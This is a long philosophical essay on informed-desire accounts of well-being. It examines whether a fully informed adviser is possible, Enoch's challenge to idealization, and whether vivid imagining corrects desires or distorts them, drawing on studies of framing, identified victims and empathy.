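Connie Rosati published a related criticism in 1995. She supposes that there could be a fully informed adviser and asks why anyone should care what that adviser wants. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely tells friends about their faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes the friends, this person's adviser needs to empathise with them. But if the person has no empathy, they may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, people who hate chocolate don't have to order chocolate pie just because an imagined version of them is obsessed with it.

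Rosati relies on the principle that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), she thinks that learning what they would want for themselves if fully informed should have some pull on people, even if the thing itself doesn't. Yet they may say that this fully informed person is not really them. Rosati isn't sure how strong the argument is. She allows that the fully informed adviser can have authority as long as her point of view addresses the concerns that made people look for a better-informed opinion. If Clare wants to know whether she would regret having a child, an adviser who remembers motherhood addresses that concern, even if her taste in music has changed. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care about such advice.

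Rosati also worries that becoming fully informed could change people's characters for the worse. Beaulieu replies that the changes a full-information account requires are beneficial. Some probably are, since it is good to be less confused. But a theory that defines a person's good by the adviser's wishes can't use what is good for that person to decide who is fit to be the adviser. A man without empathy who acquires some may be glad afterwards, even if the prospect might have appalled him before.

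In her other argument, Rosati denies that a fully informed adviser is possible. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy, because people end up with the same palate whichever they eat. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is different, because it is partly a choice about which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normally, people can fully appreciate each life only if they are already a certain kind of person. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

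Norlin objects that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to awkward problems. People do sometimes live both kinds of life. A man who was obtuse at twenty and attentive at forty can remember how restful it was not to notice when he had hurt someone. But he compares the two lives with the sensibilities he has at forty, and he might find that memory shameful. Mill's competent judges are in the same position, because they know both higher and lower pleasures but compare them after acquiring a taste for the higher.

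One response is to require less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the adviser knows everything about the options. If full information means only everything the person is *capable* of knowing, the adviser can keep one personality, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the resulting account. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which people are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

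This makes the adviser more like a real person, but much depends on what "capable" means. While Mary is locked in, she isn't capable of knowing what red looks like, so she would already be fully informed about the wall. If she counts as capable because she could know it if someone opened the door, then the man without empathy may also count as capable, because patient friends or enough hardship could teach him. To exclude him, the theorist has to say how much people can change and still count as having been capable of knowing what they learn. Rosati's question about who the adviser is would then become a question about how much change to allow.

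### Comparing lives two at a time

Another option is to keep the full set of experiences but simplify the adviser's task. Gwern describes a proposal from Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis on phenomenal well-being, in which the adviser compares lives in pairs. She can re-enter each life as often as she likes, forgetting everything else while she is in it. Each life gets two points for every comparison it wins and one for every comparison too close to call.

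The points system handles cases where the adviser can't tell which of two lives is more satisfying, a problem that also arises when people rank ice creams. Suppose the adviser can't separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but clearly finds X more satisfying than Z. If "too close to call" meant "equal", X would have to equal Z. Under the points system, a life gets two points for each life it beats and one for each tie, so X gets 3, Y gets 2 and Z gets 1. As long as the adviser misses only differences smaller than some fixed amount, this method never ranks a less satisfying life above a more satisfying one. Campbell admits that the ranking won't be perfectly precise, but people trust their own rankings of ice creams, which are even less precise.

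Campbell also expects different advisers to agree, because how satisfying a life feels to the person living it is a fact about that life. If Tom's advisers at twenty and at fifty both experience the monk's peace exactly as the monk did, they should rank it the same, and Sobel's problem of conflicting voices does not arise.

The method succeeds because the adviser reports only how good each life felt, not which one she wants for Tom. The most satisfying life open to Tom might be that of a serial killer who enjoys every minute, and an adviser could rank it first while hoping that Tom never leads it. Once someone asks which life she *prefers* for Tom, she has to answer as a particular person, and Rosati's difficulty applies again. Pairwise comparison may therefore show that one mind could take in the facts about incompatible lives, but not that it would have a stable preference among them, which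 a full-information test needs.

### What the adviser could pass on

Shemmer thinks that Sobel and Rosati are right about the usual version of the theory, but he sets their argument aside to ask what an adviser could do with all her experience. Railton's test depends on what she wants the actual person to want, so she needs some way of getting from her own tastes to advice that suits that person. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this shows only what would suit the man. Telling the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, since being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory is meant to define.

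Shemmer requires instead that the advice be reasonable, and that the person, or at least someone they have good reason to trust, could in principle see the justification for it. He uses a variant of Williams's gin example, in which a man who hates bitter lemonade is about to drink some, thinking it is gin. It would be odd for his adviser to want him suddenly to have a different desire, unconnected to anything he knew or wanted a moment earlier. If she imagines him knowing everything she knows, he becomes a copy of her, and his good no longer differs from hers. She should therefore want him to have only those desires he could rationally adopt on learning that she wanted him to have them.

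In Williams's original case, where the glass contains petrol, the advice passes easily. Someone could show the man that it is petrol, and he already wants to stay alive. But now suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his adviser has discovered that vanilla is wonderful. Shemmer gives three reasons why she can't justify recommending it:

- Her experience caused her to prefer vanilla, but it gives the man a reason to want it only if vanilla is a means to something he already wants or should want.
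- She may say that it gives the same delight as something he once enjoyed and would like to feel again, but neither he nor anyone he trusts can check whether the two feelings are alike.
- She goes on living and each new moment may change her preferences, so if her advice depended on them there would be no fixed answer to what is good for him.

The remaining advice tells people how to get what they already want, or should want, using information that is at least in principle public. Shemmer finds this unsatisfactory as an account of well-being. In one of his examples, a man in the mood for an action film sees the latest Bond film, which is good of its kind, and has a terrible time. He would have loved a serious drama. Most people would say the drama would have been better for him, but his adviser can't justify recommending it because she knows this only from watching it. In another example,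 a bigot's adviser has lost his prejudice after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man. He now thinks the bigot would be far happier without the prejudice, but the bigot could only conclude that his adviser had gone mad.

Shemmer is too strict about what people can check. An adviser can earn trust by predicting correctly, even though nobody can compare two feelings side by side. If she has correctly predicted that the man would like mangoes, dislike olives and finish the rum and raisin, her word is good evidence about vanilla. Mary has the same kind of reason for entering the Mystery Closet, and strangers' reports proved useful in the speed-dating experiment. An adviser who shares the man's body and history should be an even better guide. She could have warned him about the Bond film, although the bigot would probably never let her build up a record of correct predictions.

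The objection that experience only causes preferences is harder to assess. Shemmer says that the man's well-being can't depend on a preference for vanilla that he doesn't have. But full-information theorists hold that it can, so Shemmer comes close to assuming that they are wrong. Sobel uses their view to explain why pineapple could be good for someone with no wish to taste it. Shemmer's objection is stronger against Railton, whose adviser recommends desires and so needs some reason to recommend one rather than another. The worry about the adviser's changing preferences is a version of Sobel's problem of many voices, which a track record doesn't solve.

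If the man does trust her, he can order vanilla on her word. He will then want it without being able to imagine how it tastes, and his desire may be sensible. A full-information test that works through an adviser therefore requires someone to have had the experience and to represent it vividly, but that need not be the actual person. This is easy to arrange for vanilla ice cream. For Tom's monastery and racecourse, the adviser would also have to remain one person with one set of preferences after living both lives, and neither a good memory nor a record of accurate predictions guarantees that.

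## Why vividly informed desires should carry authority

Suppose Tom's adviser keeps one steady set of preferences after living both lives, and she wants him to enter the monastery. Tom wants to be a bookmaker. He could accept that she knows far more than he does and still ask why her wish should count for more than his own. If a monk's life is good for Tom regardless of what anyone wants, and she has noticed this, her wish counts for more because well-informed people notice more. But many full-information theorists think desires are what make a life good for Tom, and then it is less clear why those desires have to be informed.

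### Lewis on desiring to desire

In his part of the symposium by Smith and colleagues, Lewis starts from a definition that he calls schematic:

*X is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value X under ideal conditions.*

This is not very informative until Lewis explains what valuing is and which conditions are ideal. He thinks that valuing something is desiring to desire it. A thoughtful drug addict wants the daze the drug brings but wishes he didn't want it, so he does not value it. By contrast, if Ruth recoiled from electrical work but wished she wanted to do it, she would already value it in Lewis's sense.

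The ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining, as fully as a human being can, how things would be if X came about. Lewis considers people who value a life without law, custom, loyalty or love but have hardly any idea what it would be like. The fact that they value it is weak evidence that it is a value. If they imagined it thoroughly, their valuing it would be better evidence, and if they imagined it as fully as anyone can, their valuing it could not be wrong.

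Lewis could have asked for knowledge of everything, as Railton does. Sobel suggests that Lewis didn't because most truths don't show what an option would be like. Tom's adviser could learn the weight of the abbey bell and the population of the nearest town without understanding a monk's life any better. People therefore don't need to know every truth to value things well, and if Lewis is right about Mary, knowing every truth does not by itself give them the acquaintance they do need.

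Lewis called his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles", a phrase that Nolan (2021) takes as a summary of the view in *What Would Lewis Do?* The view turns facts about value into facts about human psychology, and Lewis saw why this might worry people. People might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, and it is unpleasant to think that these would then have been values. Lewis argues that his theory does not quite imply this, because people can use "value" for whatever they are *actually* disposed to value, but he admits that the theory comes "too close for comfort".

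Lewis also refuses to say that reason requires people to value what is valuable. Smith disagrees. In the paper that opens the symposium by Smith and colleagues, Smith proposes that an action is right if a person would want to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is desirable, at least other things being equal. If that principle is valid, anyone who knows about the pain and can relieve it has to conclude that relieving it is desirable, however dimly they picture it. Their desire to help would then get its authority from the principle, and vividness would contribute nothing. Smith admits that there may be no such principles. Lewis does without them, so he has to find the authority of informed desires in the imagining itself.

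### Enoch's watch

David Enoch questioned whether anyone in Lewis's position can do this. His paper *Why Idealize?* (2005) is the fullest statement of the challenge, and Sobel sets out its steps in order to answer them.

Someone who wants to know the time may first check their watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned. This is sensible because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a dying battery could not be slow, and there would be no reason to change the battery.

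Enoch thinks that informing a desire is like changing the battery. Anyone who holds that desires create value therefore faces a dilemma:

- They can count people's actual desires. This fits the idea that desires create value, but it gives absurd results. The cherry pie, for example, becomes good for the person with the allergy.
- They can count only informed desires. The results improve, but the natural reason for informing desires is that informed ones are better at detecting what is good already, in which case desires do not create value after all.

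Enoch argues that better results are not enough to justify preferring informed desires, because people could construct any number of theories that give the right results. He allows that the results would be enough if the ideas that attract people to such theories had nothing to do with actual desires in particular, but he thinks they do. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain what the person does, and Railton wanted a person's good to engage that person. Both ideas concern actual people, since they are the ones who act and need to be engaged. Enoch concludes that theorists start from actual desires and switch to informed ones only because actual desires give embarrassing results.

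A defender could compare desires with colours instead. Some philosophers think that being red consists in looking red to people in daylight. They specify daylight because a street lamp makes everything look orange, and nobody thinks this concedes that colour is independent of how things look. But people mostly see by daylight, which is some reason to treat it as the normal condition. There is no such reason to treat Lewis's condition as normal, because people rarely desire anything after imagining it as fully as a human being can. Smith thinks Lewis was right not to rest his theory on a close analogy of this kind.

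Lewis appealed instead to what people do to find out whether something is worth having. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes this as getting clear about what the thing is like and seeing whether one responds with feeling and motivation. People also trust their desires most in matters of taste, where they can usually try the thing first. If they already give more authority to desires formed this way, a theory that does the same seems less arbitrary.

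Enoch answers that the practice is better evidence for the opposing view. Ordinary people assume, perhaps without having thought about it, that some things are good whatever anyone wants. They imagine their options carefully because they expect this to help them find out which things those are. The assumption explains the practice even if it is false.

Lewis also argued that people who investigate values by imagining things fully don't wonder whether they might value something under those conditions and be mistaken. According to Lewis, they ignore the possibility because it doesn't exist. Svavarsdóttir doubts that they do ignore it. Someone may care a great deal about having spotlessly clean surroundings and doubt that this is of much value. Lewis could say that this person wants cleanliness without wanting to want it, but that won't help if they are content to be fussy. Lewis also asked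 for a detailed story in which people are disposed to value the wrong thing, and Svavarsdóttir thinks theology can supply one. A believer might hold, for instance, that God knows what is valuable and that sin has corrupted what human beings are disposed to value. Even if the story is false, as long as it makes sense to people who understand the word "value", the word probably doesn't mean what Lewis says it means.

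### What reformers can keep

Enoch makes an exception for theorists who openly revise the ordinary idea of value. They can say that it mistakenly treats values as existing whatever anyone wants, and offer a replacement that keeps as much as possible of how people talk and decide. Enoch grants that such theorists are "in better shape" to justify informing desires by pointing to ordinary practice. This is a large concession, because Sobel counts Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton among them. Lewis held that, strictly speaking, nothing meets all the demands people make of values, but that something may come close enough to deserve the name. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis failed to analyse the ordinary concept but that his theory could be defensible as a reform of it.

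But a reformer who stops believing that imagination detects independent values needs another reason to keep preferring the desires it produces. Suppose villagers ask the oldest resident about the weather because they believe that the wind speaks to her. If they give up that belief, having always asked her is a poor reason to continue. They need a new reason, such as that her knees ache before rain.

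Svavarsdóttir suggests that the reason may lie in the exercise itself. On this view, people ask what is valuable partly in order to go through the thinking and feeling that the question involves. If they wanted only the right answer, they would welcome an oracle that offered to tell them, since it would save them the work. But they might be annoyed instead, like a reader who is told the murderer's name on the first page of a thriller. The suggestion is plausible for someone like Tom, who would not have much of a life of his own if an oracle chose all of it. It is much less plausible for the smoker, who would have little reason to object if a leaflet had made her stop ten years earlier.

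### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel believes that subjectivists, his term for people who think desires create value, had a good reason all along to give vividly informed desires authority. He asks how one would carefully test which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. The tasters should rinse their mouths between flavours and be about equally hungry for each one. The organisers should vary the order so that that morning's toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. Nobody, including the person who designed the test, should know which result to hope for.

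These rules obviously improve the test, but the organisers can adopt them without believing that pistachio is the right flavour to like or having any view about which flavour will win. They only want each taster to find out what eating each flavour is like. How a flavour tastes is independent of the taster's preference, just as the time is independent of the watch, but it is not a fact about how good the flavour is. Enoch's dilemma depends on the assumption that informing a desire must be a way of detecting value, and the tasting shows that it can be a way of detecting something else, such as how a flavour tastes.

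Sobel then applies this to desires in general. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which nobody can offer her. If she accurately understood what marriage to him would be like and still wanted it, her desire would be for the marriage as it would actually be. Sobel doesn't deny that she now wants to marry him, but he claims that her desire is not truly *for* its object, which is what people mean when they say afterwards that something wasn't what they really wanted. Anyone who thinks that things are good for people because people want them has reason to care whether what a person gets is what that person wanted.

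This is a good answer to the watch example, because it explains why desires should be accurate without relying on any value that exists before them. Sobel also denies that people's actual desires have a better claim than their informed ones to connect them with their good. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and they have no reason to fear that the answer will give them an alien desire. If every actual desire counted, people would be bound by desires they disown, such as an addict's craving. Theorists are also unlikely to have chosen this test just to get the results they wanted, because its results are so hard to work out.

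In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch returned to the complaint that these theories privilege some of people's responses over others. The complaint still has force in the pineapple case. The bride's desire misses its object, so Sobel can explain why it shouldn't count. But someone with no wish to taste pineapple has no desire that could miss its object, and Sobel's view requires that a desire they lack counts in favour of pineapple. He could say that their indifference also misses its object, because it is indifference to pineapple as they imagine it. That seems right for someone who has seen a pineapple in a shop and walked past, but not for someone who has never heard of the fruit. Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how much the roles of idealization in a subjectivist theory can differ. Discounting misdirected desires and supplying missing ones seem to be different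 roles, and Sobel's argument supports the discounting better.

Hubin offers a simpler account of the tasting. The taster had all along wanted an ice cream she would enjoy, and she only learned from the tasting which one it was. If people are disappointed by something when they get it, that suggests they never wanted it for its own sake. On this account, we don't need to give authority to desires that people would have under other conditions. Sobel points out that Enoch cannot use this account, because Enoch thinks Hubin must also explain why only some actual desires count. That may be so, but Hubin could still be right about the ice cream, where his account is at least as natural as Sobel's. It is less natural for Joan, because singing in a choir may not have been a means to anything she wanted.

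### Vividness or accuracy

Even if Sobel's argument supports informed desires in general, it does not support vividness for its own sake. His tasters should be equally hungry for each flavour, so that hunger does not make any flavour seem better than it is, and a faint flavour should taste faint. If a more intense experience always made for a better-informed preference, it would be better to make the tasters as hungry as possible before they tried each flavour.

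The same is true of imagining. A job in a records office may consist mostly of slow afternoons, and an applicant who pictures it in a lively way has pictured it wrongly. Operations under general anaesthetic are a clearer case. A patient can imagine the incision in correct anatomical detail, but that is what the operation is like for the surgeon. The patient will count backwards, wake up groggy and be sore for a week. The image of the incision is accurate, but it may still put the patient off an operation that they would experience quite differently.

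The criterion that results from Sobel's argument is:

*Vividness counts so far as it conveys what the option is like.*

The facts that matter to a choice include what the option is like for the person who would live through it. When someone can grasp this only by imagining or remembering an experience, a vivid representation gives them an understanding that a plain belief cannot. If the option is an operation, its cost, its failure rate and whether the surgeon is sober also matter. But people can know these facts without picturing anything, and picturing them would not make their knowledge more accurate.

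Unlike Sidgwick's phrase "adequately realised", this criterion is not circular. The patient can compare the soreness they imagined with the soreness they feel a week later without deciding how much they ought to have minded it, although the comparison may come too late to help. The criterion leaves open how much people should mind the soreness. If two patients imagine the week equally accurately and only one still wants the operation, a subjectivist can accept both desires.

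It also handles the case of the diner who wants tripe better than Brandt's procedure does. Repeatedly thinking about where tripe comes from may destroy the desire, but those thoughts misrepresent the dinner if the diner would spend it enjoying the onions and talking to a friend. The diner should take the thought of a cow's stomach into account if it would return with every mouthful, because it would then be part of what the dinner is like.

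Sidgwick's demand for an emotional forecast could mean that people should know what they will feel, or that they should feel something now. Someone considering a parachute jump needs some idea of the fear they will feel at the open door, because that fear is part of the jump. The queasiness they feel at home while thinking about it is a reaction to the thought. It may help them guess how frightened they will be, but it gives them no other information about jumping.

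The smoker probably got a more accurate idea of what dying was like for her uncle by sitting at his bedside than she had from the mortality figures. To that extent, her new desire has more authority than the old one. But she still needed the figures to know how likely she was to die the same way.

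## Whether vividness corrects desires or distorts them

Accurate, vivid thoughts can change a desire in a way that hardly anyone would call an improvement. Allan Gibbard used examples of this in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) to argue against Brandt's procedure of repeated vivid reflection. In one example, a person eating with others thinks about the churning stomachs and half-digested food inside everyone at the table. Someone who dwelt on this often enough might become too disgusted to eat in company. The thoughts would all be true, and the person could have had them while alert and without pressure from anyone. Brandt would then have to call the person's earlier wish to eat with others irrational, but it seems more natural to say that the person has developed a phobia.

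A defender of Brandt could doubt that this would happen, because disgust often wears off. Medical students who feel sick at their first dissection usually get used to it, and Brandt's own psychological theory predicts this, since they see the unpleasant sight repeatedly and nothing bad follows. So the wish to eat with friends might disappear after ten repetitions and come back after a hundred. But whether it is rational to eat with friends shouldn't depend on how easily someone is disgusted or when they stop reflecting.

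The dinner is less of a problem if vividness counts only so far as it conveys what an option is like, because the diners don't experience each other's digestion. Temptation is harder to deal with. Suppose a planning officer has refused bribes for twenty years with little thought. A developer offers her one, and she spends several evenings picturing the flat it would pay for, with no damp and a lift for her mother. Her picture is accurate, and by the end of the week she wants to take the money. She now understands better what living in the flat would be like, but most people would say that she saw the matter more clearly before she started picturing it.

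### Two accounts of one operation

These examples don't rule out an ideal way of picturing the facts that would avoid such effects. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), doubted that there is one. People can represent the same fact in many different words or images, which can affect their desires differently even if all are vivid. There may then be no single answer to what a person would want if vividly informed. Don Loeb similarly objected in 1995 that if people's reactions depend on how they receive the information, full-information theorists have to say which way of presenting it counts.

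Suppose Irene, who is sixty-eight, is wondering whether to have her bad knee replaced. Her hospital offers two booklets by former patients. Both writers had the same operation and recovered at the same rate, and both cover the whole period from the first night to the second year.

The first booklet describes the writer's six weeks of recovery in eleven pages. It begins at three in the morning, when her knee is hot and so tight that the skin shines, the ice pack has slid off again, and her next tablet isn't due for two hours. On the fourth day a physiotherapist bends the leg a little further than she thinks it will go. At home she climbs the stairs sitting down, pushing with her good leg. On the twelfth page she reports that she now walks without pain, although she can't kneel.

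The second booklet opens fourteen months after the operation at a bus stop, where the writer notices she has carried two bags from the market without thinking about her knee. She stands through a school concert, walks the dog round the reservoir in the rain, and weeds the borders from a stool because she can't kneel. A paragraph near the end mentions six weeks of bad nights, painful exercises and going upstairs sitting down.

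Neither booklet contains anything false, and both describe the operation from the patient's side. A full-information theorist could fairly object that they give different details, so Irene should read both. But she still can't think about everything at once, and whichever booklet she read last will probably be more vivid to her. A simple model shows how much this could matter:

*pull of an option = the sum, over its features, of vividness × importance to the person*

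Suppose Irene values the recovery at −6 and the later years at +8, and the booklet she read last makes its main subject twice as vivid as the other. If she finishes with the booklet on the recovery, the operation scores 1 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = −2, and she decides to put up with the knee. If she finishes with the booklet on the later years, she has the same information, but the operation scores 0.5 × (−6) + 1 × 8 = 5, and she books a date.

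Choices about surgery can change with much smaller differences in presentation. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many of 100 patients would be alive after the treatment, after one year and after five years. Others read how many would be dead, which is the same information. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those given survival figures and 44% of those given death figures. Neither version was especially vivid, so presentation can affect choices even without vividness. But two vivid accounts can differ in many more ways than these two sets of figures did.

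An ideal adviser would have the same difficulty. Shemmer imagines one who converts to a religion, which his information permits but does not require. If the same information, arranged differently, would have left him an atheist, it is hard to see why his new wishes should settle what is good for anyone.

Velleman's argument doesn't make every informed desire indeterminate. People who know that a glass contains petrol and want to stay alive won't want to drink it, however it's described. But Irene has strong considerations on both sides, so a change of emphasis can tip her choice. People usually want advice about choices like hers, and a theory that gives no answer in such cases is much less useful than it seemed.

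### A girl and a page of statistics

Psychologists have looked for a similar effect in charitable giving. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, approached 121 people in a student centre in Pennsylvania. They paid each person five dollars for an unrelated survey, then handed over a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, while others had a photograph and short description of one little girl. All the letters said the money would go towards the same food crisis. People whose letter featured the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the facts.

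Half the participants had first read a note explaining that people usually react more strongly to a particular person in trouble than to statistics. Of these participants, those who saw the girl gave $1.36 and those who read the facts gave $1.26. The note made donations more consistent, but only because those who saw the girl gave less.

Small and colleagues say there is no correct value of a life, so the donations can't show whether people gave too much to the girl or too little to everyone else. They therefore don't conclude that the photograph distorted people's generosity and the note corrected it. Sidgwick might have said that people gave too little to everyone else, because those who read only the facts may have been like the champagne drinker, who foresees the hangover without feeling it in advance.

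The experiment also gives only weak evidence that feeling caused the difference. Participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, and how far they felt they ought to help. Those who saw the girl did not give significantly higher ratings. But among people who saw her without reading the note, ratings correlated more strongly with donations (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39).

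An earlier study, Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), used no photograph. It tested whether people would give more once the victim had been chosen, even if they learned nothing about that person. The researchers asked for donations to build a house for a needy family, and told some people that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would do so later. Neither group learned which family it was, but people gave more if the choice had already been made. If this is right, some of the apparent effect of vivid detail may come merely from knowing that there is a particular person to help.

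Later evidence suggests that identifying a victim has very little effect on helping. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, which would account for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the same studies, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and got a correlation of 0.002. They also tried to replicate the experiment with the little girl, and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. In the original experiment, identifying the victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations that the other factors left unexplained. In the replication it accounted for none, and the 95% confidence interval went up to only 0.3%.

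Critics who think vividness distorts desires should therefore not rely much on this effect. They also have to explain why people with vivid imaginations aren't easier to influence. In four studies of different kinds of decision, Pham, Meyvis and Zhou's *Beyond the Obvious* found that vivid information rarely had more influence on people who habitually form vivid images, and sometimes had less. Perhaps these people also picture the dull information, so the vivid part stands out less.

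### Moving one child up the list

The case for distortion is stronger when people have to be fair to several others at once. *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Daniel Batson and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a charity's waiting list for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. The researchers asked some participants to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. All of them could then move her to the front of the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her, compared with nearly three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings.

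Both groups heard the same interview, so extra facts from the tape can't explain why some participants moved Sheri. Those who imagined her feelings may have understood her situation better, but they had learned nothing that gave her a stronger claim than the other children. Some of them may have guessed what the researchers expected, and each group had only about thirty people. Still, the experiment is better evidence of distortion than the donations, because the participants knew why the other children were ahead of Sheri, and that gives a standard against which to judge their decisions.

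Paul Bloom discusses this experiment in *Against Empathy* (2016). He uses "empathy" to mean feeling what one takes another person to be feeling, and he compares it to a spotlight. It makes one person's suffering very clear while leaving everyone else in the dark, and people tend to point it at those who are close to them, attractive or similar to themselves. It also doesn't respond properly to numbers, because nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. Bloom thinks people should instead rely on compassion, meaning caring about others without sharing their feelings, and use reason to work out how to help.

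Part of Bloom's case rests on research about identified victims, and that part now looks weak, but the problem with numbers does not depend on those experiments. A person can picture a crowded ward, but the picture will be much the same whether the country has four thousand patients or forty thousand. Someone who wants to give the larger programme ten times as much funding wants this because they have read the figure, not because they have a clearer picture.

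A defender of vividness can reply that Batson's participants went wrong because they imagined only one child. If they had heard interviews with every child on the list, they might have left Sheri where she was. The planning officer similarly pictured only the flat, and Irene's two booklets each concentrated on one part of the operation. On this view, the problem is that only some of the facts were vivid.

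### Making every fact equally vivid

The obvious remedy is to treat all the facts alike:

*A's desire is rational if and only if A would have it when A represents every relevant fact equally vividly.*

Equal vividness would help Irene. In the simple model, the operation scores −6 + 8 = 2 if both parts are fully vivid and −3 + 4 = 1 if both are half as vivid, so she should have it either way. Equal vividness would probably have helped the other children on Sheri's list too, and Brandt wanted something close to it.

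Brandt quotes the psychologist Roger Shepard's observation that people sometimes realise after a choice that it was not the best one even by their own standards. Presumably they had failed to picture something properly. But *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that Brandt gives no further criterion for representing the alternatives adequately, so his only answer is that each should be represented "as vividly as everything else".

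That answer depends on what counts as one fact. Irene's recovery could count as one fact or as three: the bad nights, the exercises and the stairs. If she pictures each of the three as vividly as she pictures walking without pain, she will have three unpleasant scenes in mind and one pleasant scene. She could restore the balance by dividing the later years into the market, the concert and the reservoir, but the idea of equality doesn't determine how finely she should divide them. If she counted each day separately, fifteen good years would far outweigh six bad weeks, but she would be assuming that every day matters equally.

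Trivial facts are another problem. The hospital charges for parking, and Irene will have to find change for the machine. If she pictures the machine as vividly as the pain, it will influence her far more than it should. The model avoids this because the parking charge gets a tiny number for importance, which stays tiny when multiplied. But that works only because the model assigns importance separately from vividness. The worry about distortion is that vivid thoughts may move people out of proportion to how important the facts are to them.

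Some considerations also give people very little to picture. The planning officer refused bribes because the decision was not hers to sell, not because she might be caught. She can imagine a neighbour whose garden loses its light, but taking the bribe would be just as wrong if the development did no harm. A promise, a right or one's place in a queue can matter a great deal without looking or feeling like anything in particular. People who have to make these considerations as vivid as a new flat will have to invent images, and the images will influence them in ways that the considerations themselves might not.

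Applying the requirement that all facts be equally vivid takes a standard of what matters, even though stating it doesn't. The theorist has to decide how to divide up the facts and what to do with those that can't be pictured, and both decisions affect the result.

### Making vividness fit importance

One could try to avoid the parking machine problem by requiring each fact to be as vivid as it is important. The bad nights should then be much more vivid to Irene than the parking charge, and the planning officer should think about her duty more than about the lift. This is excellent advice, but as a definition of rational desire it has the same defect as "due weight", unless the theorist can measure importance without deciding what ought to matter.

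One possible measure of how vivid each outcome should be is how strongly Irene would feel it, and for how long. Suppose her pain is 3 out of 10 now and would stay at that level for fifteen years, or about 780 weeks, without the operation. With the operation, she would have six weeks of pain at 6 out of 10 and then none. That is 6 × 6 = 36 units of pain with the operation and 3 × 780 = 2,340 without it. By this measure, the years without the operation should be sixty-five times as vivid to her as the recovery, and she would presumably arrange the operation at once.

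The calculation uses only facts about how much things hurt. But using it to measure importance assumes that pain adds up over time, that a week of pain at 6 is exactly as bad as two weeks at 3, and that pain in ten years counts as much as pain next month. It also assumes that nothing matters except pain, so the planning officer's duty would get no vividness. These assumptions are views about what matters, and many thoughtful people reject them.

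The theorist could instead set vividness by how much people already care about things. Irene cares a lot about walking the dog, so the reservoir should be vivid to her. This requires no outside standard, but it gives the test much less power to correct desires. If a smoker cares enormously about cigarettes and hardly at all about being alive at seventy, she would picture the cigarettes in great detail and her death rather dimly, and end up wanting what she wanted before. The test could still correct mistakes about means, but Hume had already allowed for that.

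There are also two ways to understand a desire's survival in a test like Brandt's, which *Brandt's Instrumentalism* calls the democratic and elite interpretations. On the democratic interpretation, any desire that survives is rational because it survives, whatever made it survive. On the elite interpretation, a desire survives because confronting the facts has helped the person recognise that it is rational. Piper thinks that Brandt chose the democratic interpretation. Proportional vividness makes sense on the elite interpretation, because people who can recognise what is important can adjust their attention to it. But then the test is not what makes it important. Brandt could not adopt the elite interpretation without giving up the hope of defining rational desires by their response to facts.

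Philosophers who think some things matter regardless of what anyone wants don't have this difficulty. They can say that a person should picture the facts in proportion to their importance because people who do so are more likely to desire what is good. Enoch said that people naturally take this position when they inform their desires.

### Keeping only vividness that informs

The remaining reply is to admit vividness only when it gives a person information. This criterion came out of Sobel's ice-cream tasting, and the theorist can state it without saying what matters. Irene can check the first booklet's account of the nights just by asking several people who have had the operation.

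This reply also gives people a reason to stop picturing an experience. Once Irene knows what the second night is like, she learns nothing new by imagining it another nine times, and any further effect on her desire comes from repetition. Brandt's procedure requires repetition, so the criterion would rule out much of what makes that procedure effective. However, as the experiments on torture suggested, people's grasp of a pain can fade. Irene may then need to imagine the night again to recover that information, but she could stop once she had it.

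The planning officer could stop sooner too. After the first evening she knew what the flat would be like, so on this criterion the later evenings gave her desire no further authority. That seems right, although it doesn't help if the first evening was enough to make her want the money. Her desire would then count as well informed about the flat, but the criterion doesn't address whether she may sell planning permission.

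Sheri's case shows that accurate information can mislead if it covers only some of the people affected. Listeners who imagined her feelings may well have learned something true about her, but they knew nothing comparable about the other children. A theorist should therefore also require information about everyone with a claim to the treatment. This brings back part of the equality requirement in a more manageable form, because listeners need to know what waiting is like for each child but don't have to think about them all with the same intensity. The theorist still has to say whose experiences are relevant. If the test concerns only what the listener wants, someone who cares only about Sheri has no reason to learn about the others. Requiring that listener to consider them anyway would add a standard of fairness to the test.

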